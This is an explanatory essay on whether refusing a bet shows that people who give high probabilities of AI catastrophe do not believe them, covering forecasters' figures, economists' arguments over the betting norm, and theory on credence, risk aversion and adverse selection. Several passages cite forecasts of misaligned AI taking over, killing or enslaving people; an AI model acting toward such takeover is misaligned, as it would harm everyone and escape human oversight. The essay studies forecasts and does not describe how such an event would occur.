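# Willingness to bet as a test of sincerity about AI risk

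## What a bet is supposed to test

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly estimated how likely it is to kill everyone, and their estimates range from about 2% to over 95%. Others doubt that these people believe their own estimates. Economists have long favoured offering a bet as a way to settle such doubts. Someone who thinks an event is likely should welcome a bet on it at the odds a disbeliever would give, and if he refuses, he may not believe his estimate. People disagree about whether this reasoning still works when the event would kill everyone, including both bettors.

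In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who insisted that the fear inside the laboratories was not a marketing stunt. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger also said he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. In November Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety group Redwood Research, made a shorter-term forecast. *Why don't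 people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year misaligned AI stops people going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

Critics test the sincerity of people who warn of AI catastrophe by looking at what they do with their money. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026) that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and that doomers who took their view seriously "obviously would so borrow". Another economist, Tyler Cowen, asks why they do not short the stock market. Shapira takes up that challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. For households, a similar question is whether to keep paying into a pension.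 In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz raises "the question of whether people believe what they say", and suspects that for some of them the forecasts are partly marketing.

### Credence and odds

A credence is the probability a person actually assigns to a claim, which may differ from the one they state. It can't be observed directly, but betting odds offer a way to infer it, because they express a probability as the price of a bet.

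Suppose someone stakes $1 to win $4 if an event happens. If his credence in the event is p, his expected value (the average gain he would foresee over many such bets) is p × $4 − (1 − p) × $1. This is zero when p is 20%, which is called the bet's implied probability. For a stake s and winnings w, the implied probability is s / (s + w). Someone with a credence of 50% expects to gain $1.50 from this bet, while someone with a credence of 10% expects to lose 50 cents and should stake $1 only to win more than $9.

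Two people with different credences can both expect to profit from the same bet. For example, a pessimist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and an optimist might put it at 0.5%. If the pessimist stakes $1 on a catastrophe to win $49, which is an implied probability of 2%, he expects to gain $4. The optimist, who stands to win $1 or lose $49, expects to gain 75 cents. Both expect to gain at any implied probability between 0.5% and 10%, which is why a refusal looks odd to the critics. Much of the case against the test starts from two questions these calculations leave out, which are whether a winner could collect and whether a dollar is worth the same to him in both outcomes.

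Even when a bettor cares about nothing but the money, a single bet only puts a limit on his credence. If he risks $1 to win $4, his credence is at least 20%, but it could be 90%. To narrow it down, the other side has to vary the terms until he changes his answer.

### What p(doom) refers to

When someone like Hubinger publicly states a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", he is giving a probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The dispute over betting is about whether that number matches the speaker's credence. Comparing the two requires knowing which catastrophe the speaker means. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes the term to mean extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*,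 collects statements from the heads of the AI companies, some of them even vaguer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, attaches a condition to his figure (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction and disempowerment in one question.

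| Who | Figure | Event | Date or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Marcus |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | about 20% | death, enslavement or the end of normal life | within a year | Wennerberg |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | if people build AI as fast as they can | Christiano and Wiblin |
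| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%, once 10% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Smith |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | about 2% | human extinction | none given | Smith |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | Axios |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 survey | at least 10%, from over half of them | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none given | Alexander |
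| 89 superforecasters and other experts | 0.38% | human extinction | by 2100 | The Irish Times |
| The same group | 2.1% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | by 2100 | The Irish Times |

The last two rows show how much the choice of event matters. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction, and their group's figure rises more than fivefold when the question changes from everyone dying to a tenth of humanity dying. Christiano's coin flip is not a forecast of what will happen, because it assumes people build as fast as they can, and he hopes they will do better. Another of his figures concerns a capability rather than a disaster, so a bet on it could pay out even if nobody died. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that, on the current path, he sees a one-in-three chance within a year of a superintelligence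 powerful enough to overthrow the government.

Dates slip just as easily. Shendruk repeats Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and a few lines later has AI destroying us by 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written "by the end of the decade". If the risk were even from year to year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 4% over the first four. A pessimist who would break even on the decade at $1 to win $9 would need about $23 to the dollar on the shorter bet, and a critic who offered him $9 on 2030 would learn nothing from his refusal. (Hubinger's own worry, about a technology that does not exist yet, would put still less of the risk in the early years.)

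### Four properties of a stated probability

People who argue about these numbers tend to confuse sincerity, accuracy, calibration and commitment. A stated probability is sincere if the speaker really holds that credence, and accurate if it fits the world. Calibration applies to a person's whole record of predictions, and someone is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the claims they give 20% come true. A speaker is committed to a probability if they act as someone with that credence would act.

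A fairground wheel with 100 slots, ten of them red, shows how sincerity differs from accuracy. Ann has miscounted the slots and sincerely says the chance of red is 30%. Ben sells insurance against red. He privately thinks red almost never comes up, but he tells customers the chance is 10% because that sells policies. When offered a bet on red, Ann gladly stakes $1 to win $4, expecting to gain 50 cents a spin, but she loses 50 cents a spin on average. Ben declines to stake $1 to win $12, although at the 10% he quotes he would gain 30 cents a spin on average. The test correctly shows that Ann believes her number and Ben doesn't, even though his is the accurate one. This is a problem only if someone treats it as a test of accuracy. However, the test can't distinguish Ben from a third person who believes the correct 10%, says so, and never gambles, because both would decline the bet.

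Much of the criticism of p(doom) concerns only accuracy. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, grants that at least some of them believe what they say about extinction, but argues that they are mistaken. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They object that no validated model or method supports the numbers. The spread of the estimates supports their objection. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what looks like the same 2024 survey of researchers. Estimates so far apart cannot all be equally accurate, so many of the researchers must be some way off, even though all of them may be sincere.

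Alexander, by contrast, offers evidence that people who warn about AI risk are sincere. He argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is strong evidence that the fear is not a sales technique, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

With calibration the trouble is that extinction can add at most one entry to anyone's record, and nobody would be left to make it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes an attempt to get round this by way of smaller disasters. In a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives upwards, since people can observe losses of that size and may learn something from them about larger ones. (Those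 forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.)

If Shlegeris's year passes without the event, that is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gave the event a 20% chance and another gave it 1%. They gave 80% and 99% to its not happening, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the second by 99 to 80, or roughly 55% to 45%. In *AI #194*, thezvi makes the same point with the 2016 American election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance, while others thought Hillary Clinton was 99% certain to win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only some credibility to them.

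Commitment is the hardest of the four to judge, because people with the same credence can act in opposite ways. Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, but one resigned from Anthropic and the other stayed to work on the problem. Smith asks why anyone would build something they thought had a 25% chance of wiping out humanity. The main answer he finds is that the builders expect someone worse to build it if they stop, and he thinks their fears are sincere.

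### Expressive statements

Some talk about doom may not reflect any credence. An expressive statement is a stated belief that is meant to show loyalty, alarm or support for a cause, and that the speaker would not act on. An example is a football supporter who says at the start of the season that his club is certain to win the league, but doesn't bet any of his savings on it.

The supporter in the pub has not lied. A liar wants his hearers to believe something he thinks is false, whereas the supporter may never have formed a view of the odds, and he deceives nobody. Exaggeration is different because it starts from a real credence. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% and says 20% for effect will still act on 3%, and will still take a bet if the terms are good enough. People can also understate the risk. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down their phrasing for the press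 and express fear in private. Others sincerely give a number that is only rough. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Someone this uncertain could not choose between a bet priced at 8% and one priced at 12%, but should have no trouble with one priced at 1%.

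Critics often use the word "bullshit" here, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, uses it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of a claim made without caring whether it is true, usually to get something out of the audience. This accuses the speaker of insincerity, but not of lying. Shendruk means that the number isn't based on any data, which could be true even if the speaker believed it. Talking Points Memo compares the exchange of percentages to a late-night session in a student dormitory, which comes closest to the expressive statement. The article still allows that the risk itself may be very real.

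A speaker's purpose does not by itself show whether he believes his prediction. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, but a person can want attention for something he believes. Posters by the protest group Stop AI read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", a slogan that gives no probability. Yet police have arrested members for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and Wennerberg observes that no one would accuse them of not really believing it. He is puzzled instead by the calm researcher with charts. The second half of the definition, what the speaker would do, therefore matters more, and critics think the speaker fails this part of the test.

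They claim that anyone who really gave AI catastrophe the probability he states would take a bet, a loan or a market position that would be profitable at that probability, so a person who turns them all down does not hold it. This depends first on whether any such offer would benefit a sincere pessimist, who cannot collect after an extinction and may have better uses for his money before one. If one would, it matters how often sincere people refuse good bets for other reasons, as the third customer at the wheel did. We also need evidence on what pessimists have done when somebody made them a serious offer, and on whether people change what they say about other contested beliefs once money depends on the answer.

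## The norm that people should bet on what they say

People who demand that AI pessimists bet on their forecasts are applying a rule that a few economists developed in arguments about elections and unemployment. Shortly before the 2012 American presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough, who thought the race was even, called Silver a partisan "joke". Silver offered to bet him $1,000 on Obama, and later raised the offer to $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* recounts how the public editor of the New York Times, which hosted Silver's blog, then scolded him for offering the bet.

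Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, took Silver's side in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who means what he says, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. But an even-money bet on Obama was attractive to anyone who gave him more than a 50% chance. Silver's offer could have exposed a forecaster who secretly expected Obama to lose, but not one who thought his chance was 55% and announced 74%.

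Tabarrok's own proposal was stricter. He thought Silver should be ready to take either side at the odds his model implied, which were then between 3 and 4 to 1. At 3 to 1, a ticket that pays $100 if Obama wins costs $75. Someone who believes 75% expects to break even whether he buys the ticket or sells it, but someone who believes 55% expects to lose $20 by buying. If his critic picks the side, he can't be sure of avoiding that loss. (Tabarrok suggested a coin toss instead, and wanted the Times to stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side. That is a weaker test, because the exaggerator is then as likely to end up selling the ticket, which he expects to gain him $20. On average his exaggeration costs him nothing, although it does expose him to somewhat larger swings.)

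Tabarrok's colleague Bryan Caplan turned the argument into a general rule, the betting norm, that people who make public claims should be willing to bet on them. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he calls betting "the gold standard of belief revelation" and says a normal person who refuses to bet is "shifty as a weasel".

Robin Hanson, a third economist at George Mason, asks for less. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he regrets that most groups don't give extra respect to claims whose speakers offer to bet on them. He suggests this is because an offer to bet also sends unwelcome signals. Among friends it can look like picking a fight. It can also look greedy, because people like to think they talk for their listeners' benefit, and it favours the rich in a conversation where wealth should not count. Hanson finds it suspicious that he didn't look into this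 much earlier, and blames his own advocacy of betting.

### Precision, cost, record and silence

Defenders of the norm credit it with several effects, and only some of them have to do with sincerity.

Two people who want to bet must agree on an event, a date and a way of settling who won. Tabarrok (2013), in *Bets and Beliefs*, quotes the blogger Adam Ozimek's complaint that much online writing conveys an attitude to a position without making any particular criticism of it. That is hard to keep up while drafting a bet. Drafting a bet makes claims clearer, but an insincere person can draft precise terms as well as anyone. Precise terms can also fail to capture the original disagreement. In 2008 Caplan bet that no European Union country with more than 10 million people would leave before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until a month after the deadline, so he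 won. Readers discussing Caplan's list of bets point out that the original argument was about whether the Union was close to collapse, and that losing the bet would not have shown he was wrong about that.

The norm's effect on sincerity is that people who lose money by exaggerating should exaggerate less. Tabarrok says that even small bets change what people say. Caplan, in *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, expects a universal betting norm to rid public life of "hysterical doom-saying". His example is a hawk who wants to invade Libya but never says that an invasion would cut the risk of disaster from 54% to 52%, because such a modest claim would rally nobody. Caplan, a libertarian, openly expects the norm to make it harder to win support for new government action.

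A public record of bets is evidence of how accurate the bettor is. Caplan, in *What a Bet Shows* (2017), compares winning one bet to winning one tennis match, which the weaker player may do by luck, and a long betting record to a tennis ranking. An audience can use such a record to decide whom to listen to, but it would be just as useful for that purpose if the bettor had no convictions and was only good at spotting mispriced bets.

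In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan divides thinkers into serious ones, who measure their words, and frivolous ones, who exaggerate and claim that events have always proved them right. He hopes the frivolous ones will stop talking once people expect them to bet. This would remove insincere claims only if the people who fall silent are the insincere ones. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, agrees with most of Tabarrok's case but suspects that a betting norm would intimidate people into repeating conventional views to avoid being asked to bet. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that ordinary even-money bets penalise the most useful kind of claim, an idea that is probably wrong but that everyone else has overlooked. For example, someone who sincerely believed there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would have to turn down an even-money bet that it will happen.

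### A tax on ideas

In March 2009 a reader asked Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, about a bet that Paul Krugman had not taken up. Krugman had accused the economist Gregory Mankiw of deliberate obtuseness, and Mankiw had challenged him to bet that the American economy would grow as fast as the Obama administration forecast, to 15.6% above its 2008 level by 2013. In *Must you bet your views?*, Cowen (2009) feared that an obligation to bet "would become a tax upon ideas". He gave opinions on hundreds of topics and wanted to be free to decline every bet, even if hundreds of people challenged him. In *Betting your views, follow-up*, Cowen (2009) argued that an offer to bet might even suggest that the public evidence for a view is weak, and that very few of the scientists he most admired had bet publicly on their work.

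In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan first answered that the norm taxes false ideas. He then added that it also taxes thinking out loud, and finally narrowed this to thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. The last version is much easier to defend, but it assumes that the challenger has offered a bet on what the speaker actually said. Mankiw arguably had not done so when he challenged Krugman. One commenter on Cowen's post pointed out that Krugman thought the government's stimulus was far too small, which gave him little reason to expect the official forecast to come true. His refusal was therefore consistent with everything he had written. Another commenter replied that Krugman could have proposed a lower figure, which is fair, but this leaves the speaker to fix every bad offer he receives.

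Cowen also argued that scholars' investment portfolios "are their real bets", and that nobody expects scholars to publish those. Caplan replied that an index fund is a bet on the quality of economic policy, the resilience of the economy and several other things at once, whereas a bet isolates one question. Caplan (2009) then published an outline of his own finances. He saved about 30% of his after-tax income, paid off his mortgage as slowly as possible and kept all his liquid savings in international index funds. When he asked readers what he was betting on, they suggested high inflation, a falling dollar, efficient markets and the absence of a global catastrophe, among other things. His holdings were consistent with all of these guesses. Tabarrok's general explanation is that there are far more possible futures than assets to buy.

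In his July 2013 reply, Cowen widened the portfolio to include how people spend their time and whom they marry. He also asked why a tiny bet should reveal what anyone really thinks, since Caplan's best-known theory holds that people think more rationally as their own stakes rise. He thought small bets were more like loyalty to a sports team, which would make them expressive even though money is at stake. Caplan answers that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, and that a bet on inflation makes them think about inflation in a way that choosing a pension fund does not. That is a plausible reason why a bettor would consult his beliefs, but it doesn't explain why a $100 stake would stop him from betting out of loyalty to his side.

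### Small stakes and hedges

Caplan's bets are small, and those in Caplan (2016) include stakes of $20, $50 and $200. A reader calling himself rapscallion complained that a couple of hundred dollars means nothing to a professor and that only bets of $25,000 or more would convince him. Caplan replied in a 2010 Econlib post that if such sums meant nothing, people would readily accept his bets, but that over 95% of those who disagree with him decline. He thinks they are also risking their reputations, and that their spouses disapprove of gambling.

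This reply explains why the bets are hard to arrange, but it also makes a refusal weaker evidence of insincerity. If people turn down $100 bets to avoid embarrassment or arguments with a spouse, a refusal mostly shows how much they want to avoid those things. The money is too little to outweigh them. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim and declines an even-money bet of $100 gives up an expected gain of only $20. One of rapscallion's allies argued that accepting a bet also shows little, because an academic who makes a public prediction has already risked his reputation, and adding $100 should hardly change anyone's view of whether he means it.

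In a comment on a 2016 Econlib post, a reader restated Caplan's argument more sharply. The reader asked how a person who is too unsure of a claim to risk a little of his own money on it can be sure enough to restrict other people's freedom. This objection has some force against someone who demands a law because he is nearly certain he is right, but much less against someone who gives extinction a 10% chance. A small chance of a very great harm can justify a precaution without making an even-money bet attractive.

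Even a large accepted bet can mislead, because it may offset something else the bettor owns or has already bet on. The economist Noah Smith showed this by taking odds of 50 to 1 from one economist that inflation would exceed 5%, and giving another economist odds of 25 to 1 that it would. *Betting odds* (2015) calculates the results for a stake of $1 on each bet. If inflation exceeds 5%, Smith collects $50 and pays $25, so he gains $25. If it doesn't, he loses $1 and wins $1, so he breaks even. These results are the same whatever he believes about inflation. The excerpt from Smith in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* concludes that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor holds.

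A bettor's existing stakes can include his reputation. A commenter in the same discussion recalls that the physicist Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, which he had spent years studying. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing, and if they did not, the winnings would be some comfort. Dourado argues more generally that a person's career already depends on his views, so betting on them doubles his exposure, and a cautious person would bet the other way. By this logic, a safety researcher who has built a career on the danger of AI could bet against a catastrophe and still be sincere about the danger.

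Tabarrok accepts that Smith's bets revealed nothing, but thinks such cases are unusual. He once bet Caplan on how a particular expert would answer a question, and nothing sold on a market could offset that bet. Dourado also concludes that the expected winnings should often outweigh the drawbacks, so a refusal to bet still carries some information.

### Caplan's winning record

Caplan's own betting record is the best advertisement for the norm. In April 2016 he had nine wins, no losses and 13 bets still open. *Bet On It*, the opening post of the blog he started in 2022, put the tally at 23 wins out of 23. Someone tossing a coin would win 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so luck alone can't explain his record.

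But Caplan chooses his opponents and agrees the terms, and the people he bets against have often predicted something dramatic. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib, called many of the bets lopsided and the opposing positions foolish. Looking at Caplan's first 20 wins, Sumner said he would have expected about 16 from someone who simply took the more rational side. With an 80% chance in each bet, Caplan would win all 20 about 1% of the time, so even on Sumner's estimate he had some extra skill or luck. With a 95% chance in each, he would win all 20 more than a third of the time.

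Caplan's perfect record also suggests that he passes up good bets. An even-money bet with a 60% chance of success is well worth taking, but someone who took many of them would lose about two in five. Caplan's readers have noticed that he avoids close questions. This suits his aim of persuading people by winning, but it leaves little evidence of how well he predicts when the answer is in doubt. A commenter on Caplan (2021) proposed that he publish 50 or 100 forecasts a year with probabilities, which would test his calibration without an opponent.

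Cowen's harshest objection, as Caplan reports it in that post, is that anyone with such foresight ought to own a successful hedge fund. Caplan replies that the market may already agree with him. If he expects unemployment to fall to 4% and share prices already reflect that, he has no reason to buy shares, but he can still profit by betting against someone who thinks he is wrong. The reply is sound, but it limits what his betting record can prove. Winning these bets shows that he knows more than the people who accept them, who may be the least reliable people on the subject. He would have to beat a market to show that he knows more than the informed consensus, though this hardly matters when a bet is used to test sincerity.

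His method may also work less well for AI. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of his exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports, with "no small dismay", that GPT-4 took the same exam three months later and got a mark that would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Caplan also has a bet on the end of the world with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists. His record may be a weaker reason to take his side of that bet than it seems, because he earned most of it by betting against dramatic change in politics and economics.

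### Whether a person who refuses must be silent

Hanson's proposal is a weak version of the norm, in which a bet adds credibility to a claim but people may still make claims without betting. In the strong version, a person who refuses to bet has to stop making the claim. A commenter on Cowen's 2009 post used the slogan "Bet or shut up!" to attack the idea. Tabarrok came close to the strong version in 2012, when he said the Times should require its pundits to bet, although that would be a condition of employment rather than a general duty. By 2013 he was saying only that bets "usually but not necessarily" reveal beliefs.

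Caplan defends the strongest version of the norm. His Bettor's Oath, which the forecasting site Metaculus quotes, commits people to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when someone challenges them. He tells audiences to unfollow pundits who refuse to bet, and says that under a universal norm a public figure who would not bet large sums on his literal words would be an "instant laughingstock". In 2021 he called his position modest, yet wrote in the same paragraph that people who refuse to bet at all know "deep down" that they don't know what they are talking about. He does not say that they must be silent, but ridicule and the loss of an audience would have much the same effect.

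Critics of AI pessimists infer more from a refusal to bet than even these statements support. A pessimist who answers a challenge by specifying which catastrophe he means, and by what date, has refined his words and so kept the oath without betting. Caplan's remark about people who refuse to bet at all also doesn't apply to someone who would bet on next year's AI systems but not on extinction.

If accepting a bet makes a speaker more credible, as the weak version holds, declining one must make him less so. How much less depends on how many sincere people bet. Suppose half the people who make some alarming claim believe it, and that 8% of the believers and 2% of the others would accept a bet, so that 95% refuse, as Caplan found. Someone who accepts is then 80% likely to be sincere, and someone who refuses is 48% likely to be, barely below the original 50%. If 90% of the believers would accept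 instead of 8%, a refusal would cut the figure to about 9%. Caplan's laughingstock is someone who refuses when the norm is already universal and sincere people are used to betting. When nearly everyone declines, an audience that laughed at refusals would be laughing at almost as many sincere people as insincere ones.

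## What refusing a bet shows

Even when a bet is an ordinary one, which the winner can collect, sincere people have many reasons to turn it down.

Suppose Clara, an epidemiologist, says there is a 20% chance that a new strain of flu will kill more than 100,000 people in her country within a year. A colleague thinks this is nonsense. He offers to pay her $900 if it happens, and she would pay him $100 if it doesn't. The implied probability is 10%, so at her stated 20% she expects to gain $100, but she declines. Her colleague decides that she doesn't believe her own figure, by the following argument:

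1. Anyone whose credence in an event is 20% gains in expectation from a bet on it at an implied probability of 10%.
2. People take bets from which they expect to gain.
3. The colleague offered Clara such a bet.
4. Clara refused it.
5. So Clara's credence is not 20%.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements hold without exception. Clara certainly refused, but each of the other three has exceptions.

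### Bets as a way of measuring belief

The colleague's argument borrows from a theory of what a credence is. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a way to measure how strongly people believe things. Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that Ramsey considered using the intensity of a person's feeling of conviction, but rejected it because people have almost no feeling about the things they take for granted. He chose instead to measure a belief by how far someone will act on it, and he called the old method of proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds the person accepts "fundamentally sound". In *Foresight*, first published in 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1992) used bets to define a person's probability.

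In the version of de Finetti's scheme that Gillies sets out, Clara would name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the epidemic happens. The experimenter would then decide whether to sell her the ticket or buy it from her. Misstating her credence would therefore be risky, as it would be for Silver under Tabarrok's proposal that he take either side of a bet. *Probabilism* compares this to weighing an object on a balance. Clara would rather buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and the price at which the two balance gives her credence.

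Her colleague's challenge is quite different. He chose the price and the side, and she never agreed to take part. Gillies assumes a cooperative subject, and admits that the experiment could hardly go ahead with someone totally averse to it. A refusal is then a missing measurement rather than a low one. (De Finetti had no such trouble with his students, who gave him odds on Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.)

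In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory of how belief and action are connected. He now treated probabilities as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility, the average value they place on the possible outcomes. People can be inconsistent, so if Clara believes 20% and passes up a good bet, she may still hold the belief and be making a mistake. She may also value things besides money.

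### Good bets that people turn down

Most people would rather have a certain $100 than a gamble worth $100 on average. How much this matters depends on the stake. Suppose Clara has savings of $50,000 and values each doubling of her wealth equally, a standard assumption that economists call logarithmic utility. Her colleague's bet, with an expected gain of $100, is then worth about $98 to her. If she had to risk $10,000 to win $90,000, the expected gain would be $10,000, but the bet would be worth only about $1,400 to her. She should refuse to risk $15,000 to win $135,000, however sincere she is. Risk aversion is therefore a good reason to decline the $25,000 bets that Caplan's reader rapscallion wanted to see, but it gives little reason to decline a $100 bet.

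Defenders of betting can answer by keeping the stakes small. Ramsey saw the drawback, a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies thinks an experimenter can usually find a stake large enough to make someone think but too small to hurt him. Finding one is harder in a public dispute, because the two sides have to negotiate. A reader commenting on Carden (2013) thought that getting academics to agree on the meaning of plain words, and later to admit a mistake, would cost more than anyone would reasonably bet. If Clara spends four hours drafting terms and settling up, her expected gain of $100 comes to $25 an hour. Locking up her stake for the year costs her only another $5 at 5% interest. With better odds, such as a chance to win $1,900 for the same $100 stake, she would expect to make $75 an hour.

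Better odds won't persuade someone whose religion forbids gambling, or who lives where private bets are illegal. Clara might also be happy to bet on football but think it wrong to profit from 100,000 deaths. The usual answer is to give the winnings to charity, as Silver proposed to do. That may remove her objection, but a charity bet is still a bet, so it won't help where religion or law forbids betting. It also weakens the test if the money goes to charity whoever wins, because someone who is exaggerating can accept and treat the $100 as a donation that makes him look sincere.

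Betting can also be embarrassing. Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that a bet looks like impulsive spending unless the bettor regularly sets aside money for betting. It can also make the bettor seem to care too much about a topic that everyone else was discussing for fun. Hanson thinks even charity bets look bad, because they bring money into something people treat as sacred. Smaller stakes don't reduce the embarrassment. Betting in private would avoid most of it, but then the public wouldn't learn anything from the bet.

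### What the other side may know

An offer to bet is evidence about the event. If Clara's colleague is keen to bet against an epidemic, he may have seen laboratory results that she hasn't. Economists call this adverse selection. The people most eager to accept certain terms tend to know something that makes those terms good for them. Suppose Clara thinks her colleague would be three times as likely to make the offer if the strain were going to be mild. Her odds on an epidemic were 1 to 4 before the offer and are now 1 to 12, or about 8%, so she should refuse a bet with an implied probability of 10%.

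Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved a strong version of this point, known as the no-trade theorem. It applies to people who have already made every trade that would benefit them all, including any bets on their differences of opinion, and who then each learn something in private. If they all dislike risk and agree on how to interpret this kind of information, no new trade can be commonly known to be acceptable to everyone. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each person could gain only by winning a bet against the others, so the others' willingness to trade suggests that he has the losing side. Milton Harris, an economist, called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member.

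Milgrom and Stokey give an abstract example that is easier to follow as a bet on a harvest. Gail wins a dollar from Bill if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is bad. The harvest depends on which of five types of weather has occurred. Each bettor has a private report that narrows the weather down to one or two types, and each knows how the other's reports work.

| Weather | Chance of this weather and a good harvest | Chance of this weather and a bad harvest | Gail's report | Bill's report |
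|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Type 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Type 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Type 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the weather is type 3. Gail knows from her report that it is type 3 or 4, so she thinks a good harvest is twice as likely as a bad one. Bill knows from his that it is type 2 or 3, so he thinks a bad harvest is twice as likely as a good one. If they consider only their own reports, both will bet, and each will expect to win two times out of three.

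Now suppose each also considers when the other would accept. In type 1 weather Bill would know that a good harvest was four times as likely as a bad one, and he would refuse. So if Gail's report were "1 or 2", she would refuse too, because Bill would accept only in type 2 weather, when she would lose three times out of four. In the same way, Gail would refuse in type 5 weather, so Bill would refuse if his report were "4 or 5". Gail's actual report is "3 or 4". Bill would refuse in type 4 weather, so if he accepts, the weather must be type 3 and she has only an even chance of winning. Bill can work out the same thing about her. The bet is worth nothing to either of them, and if they dislike risk even slightly, both will decline.

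The no-trade theorem justifies refusing a bet only when its conditions hold. The simplest version, as *Learning and belief based trade* explains, assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities. Milgrom and Stokey allow people to start with different opinions about the event, but only if they have already traded on those differences. Pessimists and optimists about AI mostly haven't, and much of their disagreement is about how to interpret evidence that both sides can read. So the theorem doesn't rule out a bet between them. Adverse selection is a better reason to refuse when the offer comes from someone at an AI company who has seen an unreleased model. It is also a fair reason to refuse an offer from Caplan, who has won 23 bets out of 23.

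If Clara refuses the bet because the offer has lowered her credence to 8%, she should also stop telling people 20%. Better odds may not persuade her to bet, because a more generous offer can look more suspicious. It would help more if her colleague explained why he is so confident, or found someone with no special knowledge of flu to take his side of the bet.

Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) raise a more general problem in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A person's credence in an event may differ from her credence that it would happen if she bet on it. For example, a man might be 90% sure that he will get through the year without gambling. He shouldn't bet on it at any odds, because he would lose simply by making the bet. The effect could be smaller in Clara's case. If newspapers reported that she had bet on an epidemic, more people might get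 vaccinated, which would make the epidemic less likely. A small private bet would have no such effect, so this excuse for refusing to bet rarely matters in practice.

### A range of credences

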